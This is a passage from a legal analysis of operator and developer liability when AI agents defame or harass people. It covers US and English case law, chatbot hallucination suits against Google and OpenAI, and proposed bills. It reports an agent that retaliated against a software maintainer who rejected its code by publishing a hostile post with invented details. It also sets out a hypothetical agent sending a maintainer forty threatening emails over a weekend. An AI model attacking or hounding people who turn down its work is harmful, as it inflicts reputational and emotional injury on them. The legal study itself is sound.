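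Someone who copies a chatbot's answer into an article has plainly published it. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, a law firm's guide, gives a hypothetical in which a reporter asks an AI platform about a college football player and prints the answer without checking it. The answer describes another player with the same name, and the player the reporter asked about sues the reporter, the newspaper and the platform. The reporter in this example had read the words, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator says they did not read what the agent wrote.

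Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person can publish a statement "intentionally or by a negligent act". The operator had set the agent up with its own accounts, told it to blog often and told it not to ask before replying. They meant its writing to reach the public, whatever it turned out to be, even if they could argue that they never meant to communicate an attack on anyone. In this respect they resemble the owner of a newspaper, who can be liable for an article without having read it.

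The comparison is imperfect because a newspaper's liability usually depends on an employee who wrote or approved the article. Law, disrupted's *Defamation and AI* points out that defamation law assumes a human speaker, and that it is unclear who that is when a language model produces the text. Someone who chose the agent's task and gave it a blog does not seem comparable to a telephone company, which does not publish its customers' calls, though an operator might prefer that comparison. A court would probably find that the operator published the attack, but no American appeal court has settled the point.

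The argument is easier once the operator learns of the post and leaves it up. In Hellar v. Bianco (1952), someone had written a lewd message about a woman on the wall of a tavern's men's room. Her husband told the bartender, who did not remove it promptly. A California appeal court held that a jury could find that the tavern's owners had republished the message by leaving it there. The Restatement has a similar rule for people who know of defamatory matter on property they control and unreasonably fail to remove it. If a court extended that rule to a blog, an operator who read an agent's false accusation and did nothing would be a publisher from then on, even if they were not one before. (Hosts can usually rely on Section 230, the US statute on platform immunity.)

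### Fact and opinion in the attack on Shambaugh

Only a false statement of fact can be defamatory in the United States, but calling a factual claim an opinion does not protect it. In Milkovich v. Lorain Journal (1990), a newspaper columnist implied that a school wrestling coach had lied under oath about a brawl at a match. The Supreme Court held that the column could be defamatory, because evidence could show whether the coach had lied. Insults and exaggeration that no reader would take literally remain protected.

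Most of MJ Rathbun's post is protected. The claim that Shambaugh closed the request because the contributor was an AI is a statement of fact, but it is substantially true, since his note reserved the task for humans. The word "gatekeeping" in the title is a hostile description of the same event. The claim that he was trying to "protect his little fiefdom" is an insult, because no evidence could prove or disprove that matplotlib is a fiefdom.

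The agent also accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, citing speed improvements he had contributed himself. A court would probably treat both accusations as opinions, because a reader could look at his record and disagree. Being called prejudiced against software may not damage his reputation, since many maintainers share his view of coding agents.

The passages about Shambaugh's state of mind are harder to judge. The agent wrote that he felt threatened by its work and had acted out of insecurity. Motives are facts of a kind, and Shambaugh could testify about his. But courts usually treat a guess about motive as opinion when the writer sets out the events behind it and doesn't claim inside knowledge. The agent had researched Shambaugh's history, which might have made its guess look better informed than it was, but the passages would still be a weak basis for a claim.

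The best basis for a claim is the unspecified details that Shambaugh says the agent hallucinated. In a lawsuit, he would have to identify them and show that each one was damaging. An invented report that he had rejected other people's code to take credit for it would probably be damaging, but an invented date for one of his contributions would not.

On the public evidence, Shambaugh might lose before the court considered what the operator knew. An agent can write a thousand words attacking someone without making one damaging false statement of fact. In animal law, by contrast, the claimant can point to a physical injury, such as a torn muscle.

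### The constitutional rules on fault

The Supreme Court first limited state libel law under the Constitution in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964). In 1960 the newspaper had run a full-page advertisement in support of Martin Luther King and civil rights protesters in Alabama, and some details in it were wrong. Under Alabama law the newspaper was liable unless it could prove the statements true, even if it had been careful. A jury awarded $500,000 to L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery whom the advertisement did not name.

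The Supreme Court overturned the award. It reasoned that people who risked ruin for an honest mistake would keep quiet about public affairs, so a public official has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court later extended the rule to public figures, such as celebrities. Despite its name, actual malice doesn't require ill will, and ill will alone doesn't prove it. An agent's belligerent personality file is therefore poor evidence of actual malice. It shows that the agent was likely to be rude, but it is little evidence of whether the operator doubted the agent's factual claims.

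In Sullivan, the newspaper's own files contained articles that showed some of the advertisement's errors. The Court held that this did not prove actual malice, because the people responsible for the advertisement had not checked the files. By the same reasoning, a log in which an agent recorded that it was making something up would not prove that the agent's operator knew, unless a person had read the log.

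Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974) concerned defamation claims by private people. Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who had represented the family of a young man killed by a policeman. A magazine of the John Birch Society, a right-wing political group, falsely called him a communist and implied that he had a criminal record. The Court thought that private people deserved more protection because they have not sought public attention and have less opportunity to reply. It let states set their own standard for such claims, as long as they did not "impose liability without fault", and most chose negligence. A private claimant who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, including humiliation, mental anguish and lost income. Presumed damages, which need no proof of loss, and punitive damages both require actual malice.

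These cases prevent a state from extending the keeper rule unchanged to speech. The Alabama law in Sullivan resembled strict liability for a wild animal because it made the publisher bear the risk of every error. A statute that made operators liable for every defamatory falsehood their agents published would have the same defect, at least on matters of public concern.

The fault requirement may not apply to statements about private matters. In Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders (1985), a credit agency told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. A student working for the agency had mistaken a former employee's filing for the contractor's. The Supreme Court upheld $50,000 in presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages without proof of actual malice, because the report did not involve a matter of public concern. The Court did not decide whether the contractor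 had to prove any fault. Justice White, who agreed with the result, thought that Gertz's fault requirement no longer applied to such cases.

If Justice White was right, a state could make an operator strictly liable when an agent emails a landlord and falsely says that an applicant has a criminal record. A state is much less likely to be able to do so for MJ Rathbun's post, which was about who may contribute to software that millions of people use.

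Shambaugh would probably count as a private figure. The operator could argue that he was a limited-purpose public figure, someone who has joined a particular public controversy and must prove actual malice for statements about it. But he wrote publicly about the attack only after it happened, and in Hutchinson v. Proxmire (1979) the Supreme Court held that defendants cannot create this defence by making the claimant well known through their own accusations. Before 11 February he had done little more than apply a project rule. He would therefore have to prove negligence, and his damages would be modest unless he could also prove actual malice.

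A supporter of strict liability might object that Sullivan protects people who speak, and nobody chose to say what MJ Rathbun said. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The objection has some force when no human wanted the attack. But an operator who was liable for every mistake might switch off an agent that summarised council meetings accurately nearly all the time, and its readers would lose those summaries. So far courts have applied the ordinary fault rules to AI output, and a legislature would take a considerable risk by assuming they will stop.

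### Knowing that a system makes things up

A supporter of the keeper rule can argue, however, that the keeper's knowledge of the agent's propensity already satisfies the Constitution's requirement of fault. On this argument, a person who keeps running an agent after learning that it publishes false accusations is at fault, like the monkey's keeper in May v Burdett.

For private claimants this is mostly right. A jury could easily find it negligent to let such an agent publish posts about people without anyone reading them first. But the operator would have to know that the agent produces falsehoods. An operator who has learned that an agent is abusive has been warned about insults, and most insults are not defamatory.

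The rules also differ when the operator takes care. Suppose that after a complaint the operator hires an editor to check every post against its sources, and one well-disguised fabrication gets through. Under the keeper rule the operator is still liable. Under Gertz a court would probably have to ask whether anyone had been careless, and it might find that no one had. A statute could avoid this difference by giving operators a defence of reasonable care, as German law does for a farmer's cows, but the operator would probably still object to having to prove that defence.

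Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights commentator in Georgia, brought the first major American case on this kind of knowledge. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) reports that, after several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced an entirely fictitious summary. According to Nolo's *When Artificial Intelligence Defames You, Who's Liable?*, the summary described Walters as the foundation's treasurer and accused him of misappropriating funds and manipulating records to hide it. Riehl did not believe the answer and never published it.

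A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after both sides had gathered their evidence. The court asked whether a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as fact, and whether Riehl himself had done so. ChatGPT had told him several times that it could not open the document, and OpenAI had warned users about errors.

The court also rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent merely because it released a chatbot it knew was prone to errors. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the court thought this would amount to strict liability, which Georgia's negligence standard did not allow. It also held that Walters was at least a limited-purpose public figure on gun rights. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false. He had not asked for a correction either, so the case does not show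 what a warning would have changed.

*Walters* is a serious obstacle to treating general knowledge of hallucination as fault. But it is one trial court's decision, and the facts were unusually bad for the claimant because the only person known to have read the accusation did not believe it. OpenAI also knew only in general that its product could hallucinate. An operator who has already seen their agent invent a crime knows something more specific, so a court could accept that releasing ChatGPT was not negligent and still find it negligent to keep running such an agent unsupervised.

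Actual malice requires more than negligence. In St. Amant v. Thompson (1968), the Supreme Court explained that a reckless defendant is one who "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth of the publication. It is not enough that a careful person would have had doubts. The defendant's doubts must also be about the statement itself, so knowing how often an agent makes mistakes is usually not enough.

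Suppose an agent writes 500 posts about people, and its operator knows from experience that about ten will contain a serious falsehood. The operator can be almost certain that the agent will defame somebody, but has little reason to think that the next post is false, since any given post has only a 2% chance of containing such a falsehood. A keeper rule would hold the operator liable for all ten, while a public figure would probably fail to prove actual malice over any of them. If nine in ten of the agent's accusations were false, a public figure could probably prove actual malice, because the operator would have good reason to think each new accusation false before reading it, and letting the agent publish it anyway would look reckless.

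An operator might try to avoid a finding of actual malice by not reading what the agent writes. In Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton (1989), a newspaper had not listened to a tape recording or interviewed a witness who could have disproved its story. The Supreme Court upheld a finding of actual malice because the newspaper had deliberately avoided the truth, but repeated that failure to investigate is not enough by itself. MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent not to ask for approval, but did so before anyone had complained, which looks more like laziness than a wish to avoid learning that a post was false. The same instruction after a complaint about a false post would be much stronger evidence of actual malice.

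Some defence lawyers go further and argue that nobody can be at fault for a hallucination. Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?*, a law firm's note on the early stages of *Walters*, lists the argument that hallucinations do not result from human choice and so cannot satisfy the tests for intent. That argument holds for the individual sentence, but it leaves out the other choices people make, such as what to release, whom to let the agent write about and what to do when someone complains.

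### Repeated warnings to Google

Other American plaintiffs have tested those choices, mostly in claims against Google. The fullest judicial discussion is in the case of Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist. In December 2023 he learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution when asked. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, began writing to him. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried and failed to help, and that she had resigned.

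Google's legal department then received letters from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His claim rests on 22 statements that he says Google's AI produced between 14 August and 17 October, all of them after the letters. They include accusations that he had raped a minor, received a conviction for violating a restraining order and shot a man in the leg. (A report of the ruling, Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026), describes the case as one about Bard, but Bard's earlier statements matter only as evidence of what Google knew.)

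On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the claim. At this stage a Delaware judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether the claim could succeed. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), which introduces a discussion of the case between the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, calls Delaware's pleading rules "unusually permissive". Google did not argue that the statements were true. For the purposes of its motion, it accepted that an AI's output can be defamatory, so the judge did not decide that point.

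Google's first main argument was that Starbuck had not identified anyone who read the statements. He relied on two people who had approached him about them and on output from the AI stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that Starbuck could not claim its AI routinely produced falsehoods and also rely on this output as true. The judge thought it at least possible that the AI tracked its users and had reported the number correctly. The figure is very weak evidence, since a chatbot that invents criminal convictions can also invent statistics, and Starbuck will need Google's records to prove the number. Someone defamed in an agent's public blog post would have less trouble proving that others read the statements, because anyone can read the post.

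The other main dispute was over actual malice, which Starbuck accepts he must prove because he is a public figure. Where the defendant is an organisation, the claimant must show that the individuals responsible for the publication had that state of mind. The judge had not seen the two letters, but it was possible that they had listed the same 22 statements and reached the people who police the AI's output, and that those people could have acted and did nothing. Refusing to correct a known error can support a finding of actual malice. The judge also declined to assume that Google's legal department was the wrong place to send a warning.

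The judge distinguished *Walters* because OpenAI had won only after the evidence showed which disclaimers Riehl saw and that nobody could have expected the particular error. Google's disclaimers were not before the court. Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI produced statements that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. The judge let that allegation stand for now too, though she called the theory sensational.

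The case is harder if the letters did not list those 22 statements. The accusations vary a good deal, and a letter denying that Starbuck took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 would not have given Google notice that its AI might produce a false claim about a shooting. Google would then have known that the system tended to produce false accusations against him, but not what the next one would be. That propensity is much narrower than a general tendency to make mistakes. If Google also knew that he had no criminal record, it could tell in advance that any answer describing a conviction would be false. For those statements, knowing the propensity comes very close to knowing that the statement is false. A court that accepted this reasoning would bring actual malice nearer to the keeper rule than *Walters* suggests.

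Volokh also considered warnings important. In a 2023 article, *Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output*, he argued that a company may be acting with actual malice if its AI keeps repeating a false statement after the company has learned of it.

James Keene's case against Google, in a federal court in Illinois, also depends on warnings. Keene says he was an FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatised his story. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He complained twice that month and again after 27 June, and says Google privately apologised for an unknown error by its AI.

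Google argued in January 2026 that ordinary users would not take the summaries as statements of fact because of the accompanying disclaimers (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). In September, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed. The parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all. Keene is a limited public figure and so has to prove actual malice.

His amended complaint of 14 October adds statements from 2026. One from June repeated the mistake about a life sentence, and others from July and September called him a successful drug and gun dealer and a former drug "kingpin". The June statement is a much stronger example because Google had apologised for the same mistake a year earlier. The later statements are different, and his conviction in a drugs case makes them harder to dismiss as pure invention. Keene says that seventeen months without a proper correction shows recklessness,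 but no court has yet decided the point.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. Wolf River can point to cancelled contracts as lost business, and it wants more than $100 million, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* notes that, according to the complaint, none of the sources Google linked to supported the claim. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to the Minnesota state courts. That ruling was about which court should hear the case, so no warning to Google has yet affected the outcome. As a regional company, Wolf River also has a fair chance of being treated as a private claimant. Negligence might then be enough, and whether Google had been warned would matter less.

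By June 2026 Volokh had counted nine such claims in American courts. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes the eighth and ninth, which Sergii Grybniak brought against Google and X. Grybniak had settled a case with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, without admitting or denying its allegations. A court had found that he sold securities without registering them, but not that he committed fraud. He alleges that the companies' AI tools reported that a federal court had held him responsible for fraud, and continued to do so after he told the companies of the mistake. A warning like this is easy to act on, because anyone at the companies could have compared the output with the court's ruling.

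*When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, November 2026) reports on a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case over AI-generated content. A claim against an agent's operator would raise the question in that title. Most earlier cases raise a different question, because they are against developers over what their own chatbots or search summaries told users.

That limits what they can show about operators. A chatbot may give the same false answer to thousands of people, so a warning about the first answer is also a warning about the rest. An agent usually publishes a blog post only once. When the victim complains, the operator can take down that post, but the agent's next one may be about somebody else. But a lone operator has no separate legal department and engineering team, so if MJ Rathbun's operator read a complaint, nobody would need to work out whose knowledge counted.

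### Liability without fault in English law

English defamation law has no equivalent of Sullivan, and a claimant doesn't generally have to prove fault. In Hulton v Jones (1910), a newspaper printed a comic sketch about Artemus Jones, a Peckham churchwarden misbehaving in Dieppe. The paper said it had invented him. A real barrister of that name sued, his friends testified that they had thought the article was about him, and he won £1,750. The House of Lords held that the newspaper's intention was irrelevant. A language model that hallucinates a scandal about a real person has done much the same thing as a writer who invents one and accidentally attaches it to a real person.

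In English libel law, the defendant also has to prove that the statement was true, whereas an American claimant usually has to prove that it was false. An operator who has published a defamatory statement cannot defend the claim by showing that they had no reason to expect the statement. In this respect, English libel law is stricter than the Animals Act's rule for ordinary dogs and closer to its rule for tigers.

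English law limits defamation claims by the harm done. Under section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is not defamatory unless it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. A business must show actual or likely serious financial loss. In Lachaux v Independent Print (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that the claimant must prove serious harm from the statement's actual or likely effect, and cannot rely only on how damaging the words are in themselves.

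Shambaugh would find that difficult, because he has described no lost work and many readers sympathised with him. His best evidence would be the minority of commenters who took the agent's side. Wolf River would have a much better case if it could prove its cancelled contracts. The threshold suits agents fairly well, because it would exclude many trivial complaints about machine-written insults without anyone having to find out what an anonymous operator knew.

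The operator's state of mind can still matter in England, because a person does not publish a statement by only passively helping to distribute it. In Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica (2009), the High Court held that Google did not publish the text extracts in its search results, because software had selected them without human input. In Tamiz v Google (2013), the Court of Appeal thought that Google might have become a publisher of comments on a blog it hosted by leaving them up after a complaint. An operator who tells an agent to write a blog is far more involved than a search engine, and would probably be a publisher from the start. If a court disagreed, the operator's liability would begin with the complaint, much as a keeper can become liable for a dog's bites after learning that it has bitten someone before.

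Defences can also depend on the defendant's state of mind. Under the Defamation Act 1996, a defendant who promptly offers a correction, an apology and compensation has a defence if the claimant refuses, unless the defendant knew or had reason to believe that the statement was false and defamatory of the claimant. This would give operators who were careless but willing to make amends a cheap way to resolve a claim. The defence of honest opinion would help them less, because it normally fails if the defendant did not hold the opinion. An operator who never read the agent's claim that Shambaugh was insecure can hardly have believed it. English law might therefore deny the operator a defence for the same passages that an American court would protect.

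All this is still a prediction. As of November 2025, no UK court had given judgment in a defamation claim over AI-generated content, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025). In Germany, a Munich court has provisionally held Google directly responsible for false AI summaries (UTS, 2026).

A victim would also have to sue within one year of publication in England, compared with two in Florida. Winning in England may achieve little against an American operator. Under the SPEECH Act, a federal statute of 2010, US courts will not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as the First Amendment does, or the defendant would also have lost under American law.

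## Harassment by an agent

Most of MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh was opinion or true, which would defeat a defamation claim but not necessarily a harassment claim. Defamation law protects a person's reputation, while harassment law protects people from threats, repeated unwanted contact and serious distress, so messages can be harassment even if they are accurate and only the victim sees them. But nearly every harassment claim depends on what a human intended, knew or ought to have known, and an agent's operator may not have known that the messages existed.

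### Intentional infliction of emotional distress

Most American states allow a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the defendant must have caused severe distress "intentionally or recklessly" by extreme and outrageous conduct. The Restatement's commentary excludes mere insults and petty annoyances, and many claims fail for that reason.

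In tort law, a person intends a result if they want it or know it is substantially certain to follow. For this tort, recklessness means deliberately disregarding a high probability of distress. An operator who does not know about the messages has neither state of mind. The victim could argue that releasing an unsupervised agent with a combative personality file was reckless. Such a file makes rudeness likely, but the victim would find it hard to prove that severe distress was highly probable.

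The First Amendment also limits these claims. In Snyder v. Phelps (2011), a jury had awarded millions of dollars to a marine's father after church members picketed near his son's funeral with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the picketers because they were speaking about public matters in a public place. MJ Rathbun's post, a public argument about who may contribute to software, would probably have similar protection.

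The First Amendment protects private messages less than public speech. In Rowan v. Post Office Department (1970), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders stop companies from mailing them advertisements they found sexually provocative. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to press even good ideas on an unwilling recipient.

### American stalking laws

The federal stalking statute makes it a crime to use electronic communications in a course of conduct that causes someone substantial emotional distress, or that could reasonably be expected to. Two acts are enough if they show a continuity of purpose. An agent can easily repeat an act, but the defendant must also have intended to harass, intimidate, injure or kill the victim, or to put the victim under surveillance for one of those purposes, and a merely careless operator had no such intent. The statute is also criminal,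 so enforcing it is up to prosecutors.

California lets victims of stalking sue. They must prove that the defendant intended to follow, alarm, harass or watch them. They must also prove that the defendant either broke a restraining order, or made a credible threat and, in most cases, carried on after the victim had clearly demanded that they stop. The requirement of a demand works rather like scienter, because the demand gives the defendant notice, but the victim must still prove intent.

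The Constitution would also limit a state that wanted a looser rule. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and Colorado convicted him without proving that he understood how threatening they were. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), the Supreme Court held that the state had to prove at least recklessness, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that his messages would be taken as threats of violence. The case was a criminal prosecution for threats, so it does not settle what a civil claimant must prove.

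### The English test of what a person ought to know

English law requires less. Under the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997*, a person must not pursue a course of conduct that they know or "ought to know" amounts to harassment, which includes causing alarm or distress. The conduct can consist entirely of speech, but if there is only one victim, it must occur on at least two occasions. The victim can recover damages for anxiety alone.

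A defendant ought to know that conduct is harassment if a reasonable person "in possession of the same information" would think so. The test applies a reasonable person's judgement to the facts the defendant had. An operator who has read ten vicious emails sent by their agent and thinks them harmless fun ought to know that they are harassment. An operator who has never seen the emails probably doesn't meet the test, even if a more attentive operator would have looked. Despite the word "ought", the test is closer to the Restatement's "reason to know" than to a duty to investigate.

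The English case most similar to harassment by an agent's messages is *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd* (2009). Lisa Ferguson had moved to another gas supplier, but for at least five months British Gas kept sending her bills and threats to cut off her supply, sue her and report her to credit agencies. Her phone calls achieved nothing, and the company did not answer most of her letters. She claimed £10,000 for distress, anxiety and expenses, according to the New Law Journal.

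British Gas argued that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer had generated them. Lord Justice Jacob, quoted by Out-Law, disagreed because "real people are responsible for programming and entering material into the computer". He added that the system must at times have seemed like "a monster machine out of control".

The case helps a victim of an agent, but less than those remarks suggest. The Court of Appeal only refused to dismiss the claim before trial, and gave a provisional view on how to decide what a company knows. British Gas had also received repeated complaints, which an operator will not have received in the first hours of an agent's campaign. A later case, Roberts v Bank of Scotland (2013), reached a final judgment. The bank had called or tried to call a customer 547 times about her debts, and she won £7,500.

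The conduct must also be grave. *Crossing the Line* (Keen, 2009) places the boundary between "the regrettable and the unacceptable". That phrase comes from *Majrowski v Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Trust* (2006), in which the House of Lords held that an employer can be liable for harassment by its employees. If a court treated an agent as an employee, its operator could be liable for messages it didn't know about.

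Another rule in the 1997 Act covers people who help or encourage harassment, but it applies only to help with "a person's conduct", so it does not cover harassment by an agent, which is not a person. When the harasser is a person, the law treats the conduct as the helper's too, and judges the helper by what was foreseeable at the time.

### Animals that frighten people

Someone who sets a dog on a stranger commits battery if it bites, and assault if the stranger only expects it to. The claimant need not prove that the dog had a dangerous propensity, because the keeper used it as a weapon. An operator who tells an agent to hound a critic is in a similar position and has the intent that harassment claims require. (It would rarely be assault, because an email seldom makes anyone expect immediate violence.)

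If nobody set the animal on the victim, liability can depend on whether the law treats fear alone as a harm. In Bosley v. Andrews (1958), a neighbour's bull strayed on to a Pennsylvania farm and charged at the farmer's wife. She collapsed with heart trouble, but the bull never touched her. Pennsylvania's highest court rejected her claim because the state did not then allow recovery for fright, or for illness caused by fright, without a physical impact. Pennsylvania and most other states have since relaxed that rule. In Farrior v. Payton (1977), a woman in Hawaii fell off a rock wall while backing away from a dog that had rushed at her, and the state's supreme court allowed her claim to go to a jury.

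Today an animal's keeper can usually be liable for an injury or illness that results from fright, but not for the fright itself. A comment on negligence in the Restatement (Second) offers a rough guide to the difference. Passing dizziness or vomiting does not count as bodily harm, but long-continued nausea or headaches may. The English Animals Act defines damage more widely and would cover a psychiatric illness, but probably not brief distress.

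In English criminal law, the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 treats a dog as dangerously out of control whenever there are grounds for reasonable apprehension that it will injure someone, whether or not it does. Its owner can be guilty without having intended the dog to frighten or injure anyone. The law can therefore punish a keeper for the fear an animal causes, but only if it is fear of injury.

A keeper rule copied unchanged from the Restatement would exclude most harassment by agents, because the usual harm is distress, which it does not cover. If a legislature added severe distress to the covered harms, the rest of the rule would suit harassment better than defamation. A claimant could show an abnormal tendency, because few agents send one person dozens of hostile messages, whereas all language models invent facts. An operator can also recognise abuse by reading it, without checking whether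 it is true.

### Forty messages in a weekend

Suppose a hobbyist's agent submits code to a software project, and a maintainer rejects it on a Friday evening. The agent starts emailing her. After the tenth email, early on Saturday, she finds the operator's address, forwards all ten and asks the operator to stop the agent. The operator reads her email and does nothing, and by Sunday night the agent has emailed her 40 times. In the emails it insults her, mentions the road where she goes running on Sundays and says there is more to come. It makes no false statements or explicit threats, and it sends the emails to nobody else.

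She would probably lose any harassment claim over the first ten messages. The operator did not intend or expect them, and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to recognise harassment. The keeper rule would not help her either, unless the agent had done something similar before.

From the eleventh message, the operator knows what the agent is sending, how she has reacted and how to stop it. She now has a good claim in England. A reasonable person with the same information would expect further emails to be harassment, and thirty emails far exceed the Act's minimum of two occasions. The short gaps between them do not matter, since three abusive phone calls within five minutes were enough for a criminal conviction in Kelly v DPP (2002). She could also ask for an injunction, and an operator who breached it without a reasonable excuse would commit a crime.

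Her American claim for emotional distress also becomes much stronger. The operator has been told that the messages are distressing and can be nearly certain that more will follow, which is good evidence of recklessness and perhaps of intent. The operator could reply that doing nothing is not extreme and outrageous conduct, since American law rarely makes people liable for failing to help, but this reply is weak because the operator started the agent and is still running it. The harder dispute would be whether a weekend of emails caused severe distress, which would depend on her evidence.

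The stalking laws are less affected. Laziness is not intent to harass, though a jury might infer intent if the operator responded to the complaint by telling the agent to "respond how you want", as MJ Rathbun's operator did. Under California's civil law, her email counts as the demand to stop, and the line about her running route might be an implied threat, but she would still have to prove that the operator meant to alarm or harass her.

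Suppose that on Saturday the operator adds "be polite" to the personality file and goes to bed, and the emails continue. This attempt to prevent them would make recklessness difficult to prove, but under a keeper rule that covered distress, the operator would still be liable for all thirty later messages. That seems fair when the operator could have switched the agent off.

If the operator doesn't read the complaint until Monday, the legal position probably doesn't change over the weekend, unless a statute treats complaints as received when they arrive.

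### Weil's warning and the replies to it

The first ten messages illustrate a gap that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has described. Stanciuc reports Weil's concern that an agent may behave in ways that would make a person a criminal while "no one could be liable under current law". In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do.

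For harassment, the warning is largely right until someone tells the operator about it, and much less so afterwards. California's AB 316 does not close the gap because, as an analysis for the California Legislature acknowledges, it "merely eliminates one other possible avenue of defense".

The Trump administration takes the opposite view to Weil. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules. That may be true of harms for which carelessness is enough to establish liability, but existing laws don't help when liability requires a state of mind that no one had.

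Some lawyers reply that the agent's independence makes no legal difference. According to Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), Deborah DeMott, who drafted the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, regards an AI agent as an "instrumentality" that its user deploys. But treating the agent as a tool makes its messages the operator's act without showing that the operator intended them, and a person whose tool misfires has not committed an intentional tort.

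*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that the law has never used intent simply to describe a person's state of mind, and often infers or imputes it for practical reasons. Courts could therefore attribute an agent's apparently intentional conduct to the humans behind it. This would close the gap, but if courts always attributed the conduct to the operator, the hobbyist would be liable from the first message, however unexpected it was.

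The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would instead make developers liable for injuries caused by an AI system's conduct if that conduct would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime when done by a human. A court would presume that the system had the state of mind of a person acting that way. The bill excludes defamation. Weil endorsed a similar bill in 2025, in a statement the General Assembly released.

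TechNet (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected that the presumption "improperly anthropomorphizes AI systems", which have no intent or knowledge. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the presumption can determine which conduct a developer must pay for whether or not the system has intent or knowledge.

A more practical problem with the bill is that it makes the developer liable only if the user's negligence did not cause the conduct. In the case of the forty messages, the developer might have to pay for the first ten but not for the other thirty, because the operator had carelessly ignored a complaint. The maintainer would then have to sue the operator for those thirty, and in America she might not succeed.

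Even that defendant may be missing. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a framework by three Harvard researchers that sorts AI systems by risk and by whether anyone can be held accountable for them. The framework calls systems with owners Pomeranians if they are low-risk and pit bulls if they are high-risk. Low-risk systems without owners are foxes, and high-risk ones are wolves. Existing law may leave nobody to pay for harm done by the wolves. The hobbyist's agent has an owner, so the framework would make the hobbyist answerable for it. But the categories do not settle whether that includes the first ten messages, because they do not specify what the owner must have known.

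*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes strict criminal liability for users where the risk is common knowledge. This rule would do little about harassment until most people knew that agents sometimes harass strangers.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that there is a gap and calls it a "remedial black hole". In one example, a stock trader's parrot escapes and makes clever-sounding remarks about the markets. A listener who trusts the parrot and loses money cannot sue the trader, and current negligence rules shield the developer of a fraudulent AI agent in much the same way. Negligence law is also reluctant to compensate distress.

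Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty on developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or crime if a human did it. A general duty to avoid causing distress would be too broad, since it might make a developer liable to users who grieve when it retires a chatbot. Ramakrishnan finds some support in Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners, where New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. This requirement is close to scienter, except that the bank could escape liability by showing that it had supervised him with reasonable care.

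## Negligence compared with the keeper rule

A negligence claim against an agent's operator does not depend on whether the agent had a dangerous propensity, and it can succeed even for the agent's first attack. However, the claimant has to show that the operator was careless. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) divides the claim into duty, breach, harm and causation.

### Whether the operator owes a duty of care

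In American law, people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm generally owe a duty of care to anyone it might injure. If a landlord's AI agent controls the boilers in a block of flats, the landlord owes the tenants that duty. For other kinds of harm, a duty usually depends on a relationship between the parties. Herbosch points out that running an agent does not by itself create a duty, so a court would look for a relationship the law already recognises, such as that between doctor and patient.

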